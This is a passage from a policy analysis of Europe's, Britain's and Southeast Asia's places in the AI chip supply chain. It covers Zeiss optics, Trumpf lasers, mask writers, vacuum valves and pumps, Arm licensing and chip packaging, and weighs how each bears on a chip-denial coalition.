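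In August 2026 Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss SMT, told Bloomberg he was confident of meeting demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). He may be right about the next few years, though he has reason to reassure customers. The building dates are more useful to a coalition than his forecast. Zeiss already has the designs, trained staff and a guaranteed customer, and it has still needed more than four years to bring new production space into use. A newcomer would also have to learn how to make the mirrors. The comparison is imperfect, because Zeiss was not working under emergency conditions and a government in a hurry could convert an existing building.

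### Trumpf's laser

Trumpf, a family-owned engineering company near Stuttgart, builds the drive laser for ASML under what it describes as an exclusive partnership. In October 2025, it announced that it had successfully tested a new model for ASML's next generation of EUV machines (TRUMPF, 2025). The laser weighs more than 20 tonnes and has over 450,000 parts. Trumpf planned to start series production and deliver the first units in 2026. ASML expects the new laser to give its machines more power and less downtime while using less energy.

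The laser has to be so large because most of its energy does not become EUV light. Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, says its own source converts just over 2%. At 2%, producing 600 watts of EUV light takes 30 kilowatts of laser power, before any losses in collecting the light. Factories cut steel with lasers of similar power, but those lasers do not have to run continuously while hitting tens of thousands of flying droplets a second.

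Trumpf would still be easier to replace than Zeiss, because another team has already built a less powerful EUV light source. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, reached 43 watts in early 2014 and 118 watts in a ten-minute test later that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Mitsubishi Electric built laser amplifiers for that programme. Although 118 watts is only about a fifth of the power of today's commercial sources, and the experience is more than a decade old, Japan is the most promising place to look for a second supplier.

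Germany does not have sole control of the light source either. ASML developed it with Cymer, an American company that it bought in 2013, and ASML still manufactures in San Diego, where Cymer was based. Washington could therefore interrupt production of the light source without Berlin's help.

### What might replace the German parts

Several groups are working on other ways to print small features. Some of these methods would replace only the laser, while others would also do without Zeiss's mirrors.

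A free-electron laser sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through a row of magnets, which makes them swing from side to side and give off light. Engineers set the wavelength by choosing the energy of the electrons and the spacing of the magnets, so the laser needs neither tin nor a carbon-dioxide laser. One large installation could supply light to several lithography machines. The American start-up xLight wants to connect such a source to ASML machines, and in December 2025 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in it. The company was then aiming to expose its first wafers in 2028. If it succeeds, chipmakers could do without Trumpf, but they would still need Zeiss, because the light would have to reflect off the same kind of mirrors.

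X-ray lithography uses even shorter wavelengths and would bypass the whole German-Dutch system. Another American start-up, Substrate, went public with its plans in October 2025, when it had raised more than $100 million and showed pictures of very fine test patterns. It planned to make chips in its own factories from about 2028 instead of selling machines. Test patterns are weak evidence that it can do this, because a factory must repeat them across millions of chips with almost no defects and line up every layer with the one below. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s, but it never reached mass production.

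China has the strongest reason to replace the German parts. Langdao Silex, a company founded in 2024 by graduates of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype light source at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026. It claims an output of more than 15 watts, 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% Chinese components, and expects to bring the technology to market in another three to five years. The company did not switch the machine on at the fair, so nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures.

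Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured its 15 watts at the plasma, whereas ASML measures the light after the collector has gathered it. Langdao's own numbers support this suspicion, because a 1,000-watt laser with 2% conversion yields about 20 watts at the plasma, and a collector would lose a good part of that. Even if all 15 watts were usable, production would be very slow. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, and ASML's current EUV machine processes up to 230 wafers an hour. If output fell in proportion to light, the same machine would process about seven wafers an hour with 15 watts. The real figure would be slightly higher, since part of each cycle is spent moving wafers.

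In December 2025, Reuters reported that a separate state-backed project, whose team included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype of a complete machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The machine produces EUV light but has yet to make a working chip, according to a later assessment by Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, cited in the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Beijing is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Reuters also reported that the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. This fits the calculation above, in which mirrors that are only a few points worse undo much of the progress on the light source.

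The South Korean experts Jo interviewed doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. They were judging from public announcements and may be underestimating a secret project with thousands of engineers. ASML's history suggests a date in between. Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts to the machines in 2012, and ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume production six years later, in 2018. Six years after Langdao's prototype would be 2032. But ASML already had suitable mirrors in 2012, and the Shenzhen team may have a stronger source than Langdao's, so this estimate could be too early or too late.

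For now, Chinese factories use DUV machines and expose the most demanding layers several times. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun to produce its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is sceptical. He said in October 2026 that years earlier China had announced a machine using the same 193-nanometre light, and that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production. Both accounts can be right, because a factory may take a long time to bring a new machine up to full production.

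| Alternative | Replaces Trumpf's laser? | Replaces Zeiss's optics? | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-electron laser (xLight) | Yes | No | First wafers planned for 2028 |
| Chinese light source (Langdao Silex) | Yes | No | 15-watt prototype, unconfirmed |
| Chinese EUV machine (Shenzhen) | Yes | Yes, with weaker optics | No working chips |
| X-ray lithography (Substrate) | Yes | Yes | Test patterns |
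| Repeated exposure with DUV | Yes | Only in machines not made by ASML | In use, at higher cost |

Nothing on this list would help a coalition that lost German optics in the next few years. The American projects could weaken Trumpf's position around the end of the decade if they stay on schedule, but new lithography technologies rarely have.

### What Berlin could stop

A government can use export controls to keep goods from a rival or to put pressure on its own partners. Germany can do little more to keep EUV machines from China. ASML already needs a Dutch licence to export any EUV machine, as well as certain immersion machines, and it has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

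Germany also could not easily use its control over the mirrors to decide which customers get ASML's machines, because the optics have already left Germany by the time ASML ships a machine. Unless ASML promised to respect German wishes about each customer, Germany would have to either block the mirrors for all of ASML's customers or allow them for all.

The law also makes a general halt difficult. Zeiss's sales of mirrors from Oberkochen to ASML's assembly halls in Veldhoven take place within the EU's single market. Under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, companies need a licence to export listed goods with both civilian and military uses from the Union. For sales within the Union, they need one only for a short list of especially sensitive items, which does not include lithography optics. A member state can also require a licence if the seller knows that the goods will go on to a destination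 outside the EU, but not if a company in the receiving member state will process them first. ASML builds the mirrors into a machine, so Germany cannot use this rule to require a licence for them.

Germany has stronger powers for emergencies. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Act allows the economics ministry to block particular transactions to protect essential security interests. Such an order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. In March 2020 Germany used the act to ban exports of medical masks and protective clothing, even to other EU members, but withdrew the ban about two weeks later under pressure from its neighbours. EU law allows restrictions for public security, but the courts can review whether they are proportionate. The German government could probably order a halt to deliveries to ASML, but it would struggle to maintain it.

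A halt would not deprive factories of new machines at once, because ASML would first finish those for which it already had optics. heise online's *Lithography systems* also points out that more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from a new production line. That would give the other governments considerable time to negotiate. Machines already in use would be more exposed. Tin from the plasma slowly dirties the collector mirror, so factories have to clean or replace it periodically, and Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of collectors. How soon output fell would depend on how many spares ASML and its customers hold, which they do not publish.

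German law applies in full to goods that leave the EU directly. The export control office, BAFA, decides on licences for listed goods. The German government can place more goods under national control for reasons of public security, as it did in 2024 with quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. It can also stop unlisted goods if the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

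These powers matter to a denial coalition because some German tools are not built into Dutch machines. Zeiss's mask tools are among them, and the company recently opened a training centre in Shanghai. Vistec, based in Jena, has more than 90% of the market for electron-beam lithography in chipmaking, according to Germann and colleagues. This method draws patterns directly on the wafer with a beam of electrons, which is too slow for mass production but useful for research and small batches. Japan put the technology on its control list in 2023, but at least one other German manufacturer, Raith, was still selling it to China in early 2024. To close such gaps, a coalition would need the German government's agreement or some leverage over the companies.

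### Austria's mask writers

The pattern on an EUV mask is so dense that a machine with one electron beam can take days to draw it. IMS Nanofabrication, based near Vienna, builds writers that split the beam into 262,144 smaller ones and switch each on or off separately, so the writing time hardly depends on how complicated the pattern is. IMS leads the market for these machines, and the makers of the most advanced masks rely heavily on them.

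IMS has one serious competitor, NuFlare, which belongs to Japan's Toshiba. NuFlare sells its own multi-beam mask writers and has long been the main supplier of the older single-beam kind. If IMS stopped delivering, NuFlare would need time to expand, and mask shops would need time to test its machines and adapt their processes. But the product already exists, and any chip coalition is likely to include Japan. Replacing IMS would probably take one to three years, far less than replacing Zeiss.

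A loss of mask writers would also do less immediate damage. A chipmaker needs a set of masks for each new design but can print a very large number of wafers with it. If no new mask writers arrived, factories could go on printing existing designs, and the machines already in mask shops would keep working. Queues would form first for new designs. An accelerator company that releases a new chip every year would notice this sooner than a company that sells the same chip for five years.

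Ownership reduces Austria's independence further. Intel held most of IMS after selling about 20% to the investment firm Bain Capital and about 10% to TSMC in 2023. The United States could therefore put pressure on Intel, and TSMC owns part of the company that supplies a machine it uses. Austria still has legal authority over shipments. The EU's general licence lets companies send most dual-use goods to the United States and Japan without an individual permit, but it does not cover Taiwan, so a mask writer for a Taiwanese customer needs approval from Vienna.

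Austria's other notable company, EV Group, builds wafer bonders. It may become more important as makers of high-bandwidth memory look for ways to join chips more closely. It too has competitors, including SÜSS MicroTec in Germany and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

### Swiss valves and a Belgian laboratory

Deposition, etching and EUV lithography all take place in a vacuum or at very low pressure. Valves separate the chambers, let wafers pass between them and regulate the pressure. They have to open and close millions of times without shedding particles that would ruin a chip. VAT, a company in eastern Switzerland, is the undisputed market leader. It says it has about three-quarters of the market for valves in chipmaking, though companies tend to define their markets in ways that make their share look larger.

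Toolmakers could replace the leading valve supplier fairly quickly despite its high share. SMC and V-Tex in Japan make vacuum valves, as do companies in South Korea and the United States. None could triple its output immediately, and a toolmaker has to test a new valve thoroughly before using it in a machine worth millions, so the switch might take from several months to two years. Because valves are small and keep well, toolmakers could cover much of that time with stocks. They could not stockpile EUV optics in the same way while Zeiss is already short of capacity.

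VAT also has a large factory in Penang, Malaysia, so the Swiss government controls only part of its production. But the Swiss government can stop shipments from Switzerland more easily than the German government can stop deliveries to ASML, because Switzerland is outside the EU and every delivery to a foreign toolmaker is an export. Swiss neutrality could make the country a difficult partner. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. Ammunition is subject to stricter rules than valves, but the case shows that Switzerland may refuse a friendly government's request during a war.

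Switzerland may matter more to a denial coalition as a source of replacements for goods its members stop selling. China's toolmakers need good valves for their own deposition and etching machines. If Japan and the United States stopped selling valves to China and Switzerland did not, the Swiss manufacturer VAT could supply much of the shortfall, since it already has the largest capacity.

Belgium contributes research through imec, a laboratory in Leuven where chipmakers and toolmakers try out new processes together years before using them in production. ASML signed a five-year partnership with imec in March 2025. Imec does not supply factories with parts, so losing it would not affect current production, but it would slow the next generations of chips, and imec's partners would have to rebuild the collaboration elsewhere.

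### The six questions applied

The replacement times in the table are rough judgements from the evidence above, and they assume that buyers start without warning.

| Question | Germany (EUV optics and lasers) | Austria (mask writers) | Switzerland (vacuum valves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does frontier hardware need it? | Yes, for processors and increasingly for memory | Yes, mainly for new designs | Yes, in most chipmaking tools |
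| Share and spare capacity | Sole supplier, no spare capacity | Market leader, one serious rival | About three-quarters, several rivals |
| Replacement time | Optics perhaps ten years, lasers five or more | One to three years | Several months to two years |
| Who can stop the sale? | Berlin with difficulty; The Hague for finished machines | Vienna; Washington through Intel | Bern, for goods made in Switzerland |
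| Likely conduct | Withholding unlikely; other tools may reach China | Withholding unlikely | Backfilling possible |
| Can a coalition secure it without admission? | Largely, if the Netherlands is a member | Yes, through Intel and NuFlare | Yes, with stocks and second suppliers |

A German cut-off would be very damaging but is very unlikely. Suppose that it would mean losing a year of output, as in the earlier invented example, and that membership lowered the chance of one from 2% to 1% over three years. Admitting Germany would then save an expected 1% of a year's output, or a little under four days. That would justify offering Germany some money and a say in the coalition's decisions, but hardly a broad exemption from its rules. The starting risk is low because Zeiss has no other customer for its columns and because the single market protects its deliveries. If Germany or the Netherlands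 were no longer bound by the EU's trade rules, or if the two governments fell out badly, the same calculation would justify much larger concessions.

This reasoning assumes that the Netherlands belongs to the coalition. A coalition without the Dutch would gain almost nothing from admitting Germany for its mirrors, because it would have no one to build the machines that use them. A denial coalition has a separate reason to include Germany, because the mask tools and electron-beam machines go directly to customers and no Dutch licence covers them.

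A coalition would lose little by leaving Austria out, as long as Intel keeps its majority and NuFlare keeps developing new writers. A coalition meant to secure supply can leave Switzerland out too if the coalition's toolmakers stockpile valves and approve a second supplier in advance. A coalition that wants to hold back China's toolmakers should at least seek an agreement with Switzerland on valve exports. It would also need one with Malaysia, because VAT could otherwise supply those toolmakers from Penang.

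## Britain: Arm's processor designs and vacuum pumps

Britain supplies the chip industry in both design and manufacturing. Arm, in Cambridge, licenses processor designs, which engineers use long before a factory starts work. Edwards, in West Sussex, makes pumps for the same vacuum chambers that use the Swiss valves. Arm is much better known, but a sudden break with Edwards would probably disrupt production sooner, because factories have to replace pumps as they wear out.

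### What Arm licenses

Arm's business depends on its instruction set, the commands its processors can carry out. Programmers usually write in a more readable language, which a program called a compiler translates into those commands. Noreika (2025), ruling on a dispute over Arm's licences in *Memorandum Opinion*, explains that a shared instruction set lets phones, tablets and computers run the same applications.

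Arm offers two main kinds of licence. An implementation licence gives the customer a finished core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, to copy onto a chip and combine with other parts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft designed their Graviton, Axion and Cobalt server processors this way, using Arm's Neoverse cores. An architecture licence lets the customer design its own cores for Arm's instruction set, as Apple and Qualcomm do. Nvidia's Grace processor uses Neoverse cores, while its newer Vera uses cores that Nvidia designed itself.

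Companies that use Arm's cores rely on its engineers for each new generation, while those that design their own need little from Arm except permission to use the instruction set and updates to it, and usually pay Arm less. Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025) lists customers switching to their own cores as a business risk.

Arm charges a licence fee and then a royalty on each chip. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), it had revenue of $4.92 billion in the year to March 2026, and more than 99% of smartphones sold that year had Arm-based processors.

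In March 2026 Arm also began offering its own chip, the AGI CPU, a data-centre processor designed with Meta. It has up to 136 Neoverse cores, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a 3-nanometre process, according to City AM's *Arm moves into chips as boss says firm will deliver silicon*. In July Arm told shareholders that several customers had received initial chips. *Arm 2027 财年第二财季营收 14.4 亿美元同比增长 27% 创 Q2 历史新高* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that commercial deliveries will not begin until between January and March 2027, so the earlier chips were probably samples.

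Selling chips exposes Arm to shortages that hardly affect a licensing business. Zacks Equity Research's *Arm Holdings' Q2 Earnings Call Centers on AGI CPU Expansion* (2026) reports that deliveries depend on securing wafers, packaging substrates, memory and testing capacity. Arm expects a gross margin of 30% to 40% on the first version of its chip. Its company-wide margin is about 97%, because it can license a finished design again at almost no extra cost.

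### The processor beside the accelerator

An AI server needs a general-purpose processor (CPU) as a host for its accelerators. The host loads data, starts jobs and handles storage, while the accelerators do nearly all the arithmetic. ITPro's *Arm’s new CPU represents a major shift for the AI data center* says that hosts also schedule the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Agents run searches and other software between calls to a model, and CPUs do much of this work.

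In Nvidia's rack-sized systems, 36 Grace processors serve 72 GPUs. A direct link between the processors and GPUs carries about seven times as much data per second as the standard connection in most other servers. An accelerator can work without this link, but it may have to wait longer for data from the host processor's memory.

Arm says its share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025. It expects the share to exceed 60% by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Arm beats second-quarter revenue estimates on AI and data-center demand* (2026). These figures probably cover newly installed servers, since cloud companies could hardly have replaced a third of their machines in a year. They also include Nvidia's systems, so part of the rise reflects demand for Nvidia's GPUs. They exclude smaller cloud companies and corporate data centres, where x86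 processors are more common.

### Going back to x86

x86 is the instruction set of Intel and AMD, two American companies that supplied nearly all server processors until recently. It is the obvious replacement for Arm in AI servers because it already does the job. Nvidia sells its B200 and B300 accelerators in servers with Intel hosts as well as in Arm-based racks, and AMD pairs its accelerators with its own CPUs. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which is to build x86 processors that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs.

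Arm's main advantage is that its processors tend to use less power, but host processors account for only a small part of an AI rack's consumption. If each of the 36 hosts uses 300 watts, they use about 11 of the rack's roughly 120 kilowatts. On the pessimistic assumption that x86 replacements needed 50% more power for the same work, the whole rack would use about 4.5% more. A data centre with a fixed power supply could then install 4.3% fewer racks, a loss of about one month's installations over two years.

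Arm claims that a rack of its AGI CPUs performs about twice as well as one with AMD processors, but Zacks Equity Research reports that the comparison used an older AMD chip. AMD's newer generation has probably narrowed the gap.

Buying enough x86 processors could be harder than accepting the extra power use. Intel said in January 2026 that it could not meet demand for its server chips. TSMC makes AMD's best processors and could give AMD some of the capacity it now uses for Arm-based ones, but an advanced wafer takes about three months to process. Cloud companies would also lose the freedom to design their own processors, since Intel and AMD do not normally license x86 to others. They would have to pay the two companies' prices or ask them for custom versions.

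Moving the software should not take years. A company must recompile each program, rewrite any code that uses commands specific to one processor, and test the result. Google had moved about 30,000 of its applications from x86 to Arm by October 2025, and it found that repairing tests and build systems took more time than rewriting code. YouTube and Gmail now run on both kinds of processor, so Google could move them back to x86 quickly.

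x86's memory rules also make it easier to move software back from Arm. When several cores share memory, x86 gives stricter guarantees about the order in which they see one another's changes. A program that wrongly relies on this order may work on x86 and fail on Arm, but one that works correctly on Arm is unlikely to have this problem on x86.

### RISC-V, an instruction set without an owner

RISC-V is an open instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2010. Anyone may use it without a fee or licence, so no company can withdraw permission. The association that maintains it moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members who feared trade restrictions. A user must still design a core or license one from a company such as America's SiFive or Taiwan's Andes, and export controls can restrict those cores.

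Nvidia already uses small RISC-V cores to control functions inside its GPUs. In July 2025 it announced that it would adapt CUDA, the software for programming its GPUs, to work with RISC-V host processors. But these hosts need fast server cores, and RISC-V's are still much slower than the best from Arm, Intel and AMD. The RISC-V association agreed on a common set of features for such processors only in October 2024, and much server software still needs adapting and tuning. Since a new high-performance core usually takes three to five years to design and bring to market, RISC-V would be a poor emergency replacement.

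China has stronger reasons to use RISC-V, because its other main choices are British and American. Alibaba's research institute launched a RISC-V core for servers, the C930, in early 2025. If a coalition restricted Arm's sales to China, it might slow Chinese designers for several years, but it would also encourage more such work and bring customers and programmers to RISC-V, which no coalition member controls.

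### Taking a licence back

Arm's dispute with Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, shows how hard it can be to withdraw a licence. In 2019 Arm gave an architecture licence to Nuvia, a start-up. The contract barred Nuvia from transferring the licence in a takeover without Arm's consent, and required each side to return or destroy certain technology after a serious breach. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in March 2021. Arm cancelled Nuvia's licence a year later, and in August 2022 it sued to make the companies destroy designs that Nuvia had developed under the licence.

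The case depended largely on an architecture licence that Qualcomm had held since 2013. In December 2024 a jury found that this licence covered the disputed processors. Qualcomm's witnesses had testified that work on all of them began after the takeover. Arm's case was also hurt by internal messages, sent soon after Qualcomm announced the deal, in which senior Arm employees described Qualcomm's licence as "reasonably bombproof".

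The jury could not agree on whether Nuvia had broken its contract. In September 2025 Judge Noreika ruled for Nuvia on that point because Arm had failed to prove any harm. Arm's chief executive had told the court that licensing and royalty revenue reached record levels after the termination.

Arm had meanwhile threatened Qualcomm's own licence. In October 2024 it sent a notice giving Qualcomm 60 days to remedy an alleged breach, and it withdrew the notice in January 2025. The timeline in RCR Wireless' *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case* (2025) incorrectly records the notice as a termination. CNA reports that in a second case, a Delaware jury found in October 2026 that Arm had broken parts of its agreement with Qualcomm and interfered in Qualcomm's relationship with Meta. The jury awarded only $2, and a judge still has to decide on royalties and future licensing terms.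 Arm has also appealed against the 2025 judgment.

Qualcomm won because it had a second licence and Arm could not show harm. A customer with only one licence might therefore lose a similar case and have to destroy its designs. Arm would still need a court order, and the Nuvia case took more than three years to reach judgment. A customer beyond the reach of British and American courts could ignore such an order and keep using the files it already had.

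An export ban has a similar limit. It can stop Arm from sending new designs, corrections and technical help, but a customer would keep the designs it already has. It could go on making chips from them if it can find a factory, and would fall behind only when competitors adopted the next generation, perhaps two to four years later. That delay gives coalition members time to replace Arm and a rival time to develop its own cores.

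### Who controls Arm

Several governments have some power over Arm, though none has all of it.

| Government | Connection with Arm | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Registration, Cambridge head office, many engineers | License or stop exports of designs; block takeovers |
| United States | Engineering sites, Nasdaq listing, main customers | Restrict American-origin designs and chips made with American tools |
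| Japan | Home of SoftBank, the majority owner | Put pressure on SoftBank |
| China | Arm China, the route to Chinese customers | Hinder Arm's access to the market |
| Taiwan | TSMC's production of Arm-based chips | Stop shipments of finished chips |

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, owns 86.4% of Arm, according to Simply Wall St's *Arm Holdings plc*. It is also a major customer, and an agreement with it brought in $209 million in the quarter to September 2026, or 27% of Arm's licensing and other non-royalty revenue. Since April 2026 Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, has also led SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies. SoftBank can therefore influence Arm's strategy more directly than the British government can.

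The British government still has considerable legal power. Sending a controlled design abroad electronically counts as an export. Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can also block takeovers and some transfers of technology. In July 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing a vision-sensor design to a Chinese company. But they failed to persuade Arm to list its shares in London in 2023.

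Arm has even less control in China. Arm China licenses Arm's designs to Chinese customers, but neither Arm nor SoftBank controls its operations. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. He held the official company seal, which Chinese law requires for many transactions, and stayed in charge until 2022. So a coalition would take a serious risk if it relied on Arm China to report where designs went.

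### Huawei, Alibaba and the origin of a design

Export controls depend partly on where a technology originated. In May 2019 the US put Huawei on its trade blacklist, and days later the BBC reported that Arm had told its staff to suspend work with the company because it believed its designs contained US-origin technology. That October, after a review, Arm said that its v8 architecture and the next generation were of British origin and that it could support Huawei's chip division with both.

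The review gave Arm only limited freedom because it concerned the architectures. Engineers in Austin, Texas, had designed many of Arm's best cores, and American rules could cover such a core even if its instruction set was British. In 2020 the United States also extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Huawei could still design Arm-based processors, but it could no longer have them made by TSMC, the best manufacturer.

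In December 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba could not obtain Arm's most powerful server cores, the Neoverse V series, because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the exports. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but Arm's 2026 annual report supports the main point, stating that Arm needs export licences from both governments to sell certain processors to China and that these can be difficult to obtain.

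Arm also says that it has met demand by licensing cores just below the legal limits, and that the restrictions have not had a material effect on its business. These licenses weaken a denial policy because a Chinese company can put more of the slower cores on each chip. The company may lose little performance on work that divides easily among many cores, such as serving large numbers of users.

The AGI CPU's cores are newer than those Alibaba reportedly could not license, yet Arm told shareholders in July 2026 that it had added customers in China. Governments often restrict finished processors less than designs, because a buyer can use a chip but cannot easily learn from it how to make a better one. A coalition that wanted to deny China computing power as well as knowledge would have to control both chips and designs.

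### Edwards's pumps and gas treatment

Edwards makes dry vacuum pumps, which draw gas out of deposition and etching tools. Two rotors turn close together without touching, trapping gas at one end and pushing it out at the other. The part that handles the gas contains no oil, because oil vapour could drift back into the tool and ruin the wafers. For the lowest pressures, factories add turbomolecular pumps, whose fast-spinning blades knock gas molecules towards the exhaust.

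Gases leaving the tools can be dangerous. Silane, a source of silicon for thin films, catches fire on contact with air. Gases containing fluorine can form corrosive acids, and some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same amount of carbon dioxide. Edwards sells systems that burn the gases or break them down in a plasma, then wash the remains with water. This equipment never touches a wafer, but factories need it to operate safely and legally.

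EUV machines need especially powerful pumps because hydrogen flows through the machines to keep tin off the mirrors. Hydrogen molecules are so light that pumps move them poorly, and a leak can cause an explosion. Edwards is a leading supplier of pumping and hydrogen treatment for these machines, so the German mirrors depend on another British input, though Edwards has competitors and the mirror maker does not.

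Edwards has belonged to Sweden's Atlas Copco since 2014. Around 2010 it moved much of its pump production from southern England to South Korea and the Czech Republic. It also manufactures in China, and in 2022 it announced plans for a $319 million factory in New York state. It keeps its headquarters and important development work in Britain. A British export ban would therefore stop some equipment and technical help, but would not directly stop Edwards's plant in South Korea from supplying Samsung next door.

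Ebara of Japan is Edwards's main rival. Kashiyama of Japan and Pfeiffer Vacuum of Germany also make dry pumps for chip factories, and several Japanese, South Korean and German companies sell gas-treatment systems. None of these companies could replace Edwards's whole output immediately. A factory would also have to test each new pump with the gases and tool it was meant for, because dust or acid can destroy a pump that works well elsewhere.

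Maintaining existing pumps is a more urgent problem than getting new ones. Suppose a factory has 3,000 Edwards pumps and overhauls each one every three years, or about 83 a month. If all servicing stopped, a stock of 250 spare pumps would run out after three months. Independent workshops could repair some pumps, and engineers could postpone overhauls at the risk of sudden failures. A coalition should therefore secure spare parts and local repair shops first.

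### The six questions applied

The replacement times are again rough judgements that assume no preparation.

| Question | Arm | Edwards |
|---|---|---|
| Does frontier hardware need it? | Most new cloud servers use it, but accelerators can work with x86 hosts | Yes, factories need pumps and gas treatment |
| Share and spare capacity | Over half of new servers at the largest cloud companies; x86 supply is tight | Leading supplier with several rivals |
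| Replacement time | Months to two years with x86; three to five years or more with RISC-V | Several months to two years |
| Who can stop the sale? | London and Washington; Taipei for finished chips | London for exports from Britain; other governments for local plants |
| Likely conduct | Political withholding unlikely; Arm sells permitted cores to China | Withholding unlikely; Chinese sales possible |
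| Can a coalition secure it without admission? | Largely, through existing licences and x86 | Yes, with spares, local servicing and rivals |

A coalition that only wants secure supply could leave Britain out and lose little. The earlier estimate was that replacing Arm's hosts would mean losing one month's installations. If membership lowered the risk of a cut-off by one percentage point, admitting Britain to secure Arm's designs would save about seven hours of installations on average. A shortage of x86 processors could make the loss several times larger, but the saving would still be only a day or two.

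Edwards adds little to Britain's bargaining position because the plants that would be most useful to a coalition are in South Korea and its strongest rival is Japanese. A coalition that included neither South Korea nor Japan would face shortages far more serious than a lack of pumps.

Britain is more valuable to a coalition that wants to deny technology to China, because it can refuse licences for advanced designs that Washington might struggle to classify as American. British officials could also press Arm about the cores it sells just below the limits. A coalition that wants to count or limit chips might also seek British help with the security features in Arm's designs. Britain has already signed Pax Silica, so the members of that group now need to agree on which designs and finished processors to withhold.

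## Malaysia and Singapore: packaging and testing

Chip factories usually send finished wafers to another plant, often in another country, for packaging and testing. Malaysia and Singapore have done this work for foreign companies for more than fifty years. National Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, set up a plant in Singapore in 1968, and Intel came to Penang in 1972. Both countries now want to do advanced packaging as well. Some AI servers have also passed through them on the way to unknown buyers, which may matter more to a denial coalition than anything the plants make.

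### From wafer to working chip

Ordinary packaging begins with a test in which a machine touches the contacts of every chip on the wafer with fine needles and records which chips fail. Other machines thin the wafer, saw it into separate chips and fix each good one to a metal frame or a substrate (a small circuit board). In the older method, a wire bonder links the chip's contacts to the frame with gold or copper wires thinner than a hair. A fast chip usually needs more connections than will fit along its edges, so the plant puts solder bumps across its whole surface and mounts it face down.

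After the plant seals the package, a tester sends signals through the chip at different temperatures and compares the outputs with the correct values. For some customers, the plant also runs the chips hot for hours so weak ones fail before delivery.

### Packaging an AI accelerator

An accelerator package holds one or more processor chips and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The memory maker builds the stacks first. It etches holes through each memory chip, fills them with copper and grinds the chip thinner than a sheet of paper. Then it stacks eight, twelve or sixteen of these chips on a base chip and joins them through the copper columns.

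TSMC's method for the next stage is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC sets the processors and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. Intel's rival method, EMIB, links neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate (Jacobs, *Intel is in talks with Google and Amazon to power AI chips*), so it needs no full-size interposer. Another Intel method, Foveros, stacks chips on top of one another.

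Small error rates become expensive when many parts share a package. Suppose an accelerator has two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and the packager attaches each part correctly 99% of the time. The chance that all ten are attached correctly is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 97% per part, it falls to 74%. One failure can waste the other nine parts, which cost far more than the packaging. Accelerator designers therefore have little reason to try an inexperienced packager that charges less.

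| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packaging and testing | Very large | Large | Large, mostly in foreign-owned plants | Moderate |
| Stacking HBM | Micron | SK Hynix and Samsung, most of world supply | None in production | Micron, from early 2027 |
| Joining processors and HBM | TSMC and ASE, most of world supply | Samsung and Amkor, smaller volumes | Intel, now adding capacity | No large plant |
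| Final test of accelerators | Most of Nvidia's | Some | Little | Little |

### What Malaysia's 13% measures

Malaysian officials often say that their country does 13% of the world's packaging and testing. The figure dates from 2021 or earlier, and people still repeat it, usually without a year or a method. It covers all work done in Malaysia, so it includes the plants of Intel, Infineon and NXP as well as those of Malaysian companies.

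The figure would mean very different things depending on whether it counts chips, revenue or capacity. The industry sells roughly a trillion chips a year, including the simplest parts. Ten million accelerators, a generous estimate, would be 0.001% of that total. If the 13% counts chips, Malaysia's share would be about the same whether it packaged every accelerator in the world or none.

Malaysia's government wants the country to capture 7% of the global market for advanced packaging, according to Malay Mail's *Mosti launches RM185m initiative to develop homegrown advanced semiconductor technology* (2026). This target implies that Malaysia's current share is below 7%. Its share of accelerator packaging is probably close to zero.

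AI servers also need ordinary chips, such as those that regulate power, and Malaysian plants package many of these. A missing part worth a few dollars can hold up an expensive machine, as carmakers found when Malaysia shut factories during the pandemic in 2021. Intel's plants in Penang also provide a large part of its packaging capacity. Intel's server processors are already scarce, and they are the main substitute if a coalition loses the designs of Arm, a British company. Losing both Britain and Malaysia would therefore do more damage than the sum of the two separate losses.

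### Intel's unfinished plant

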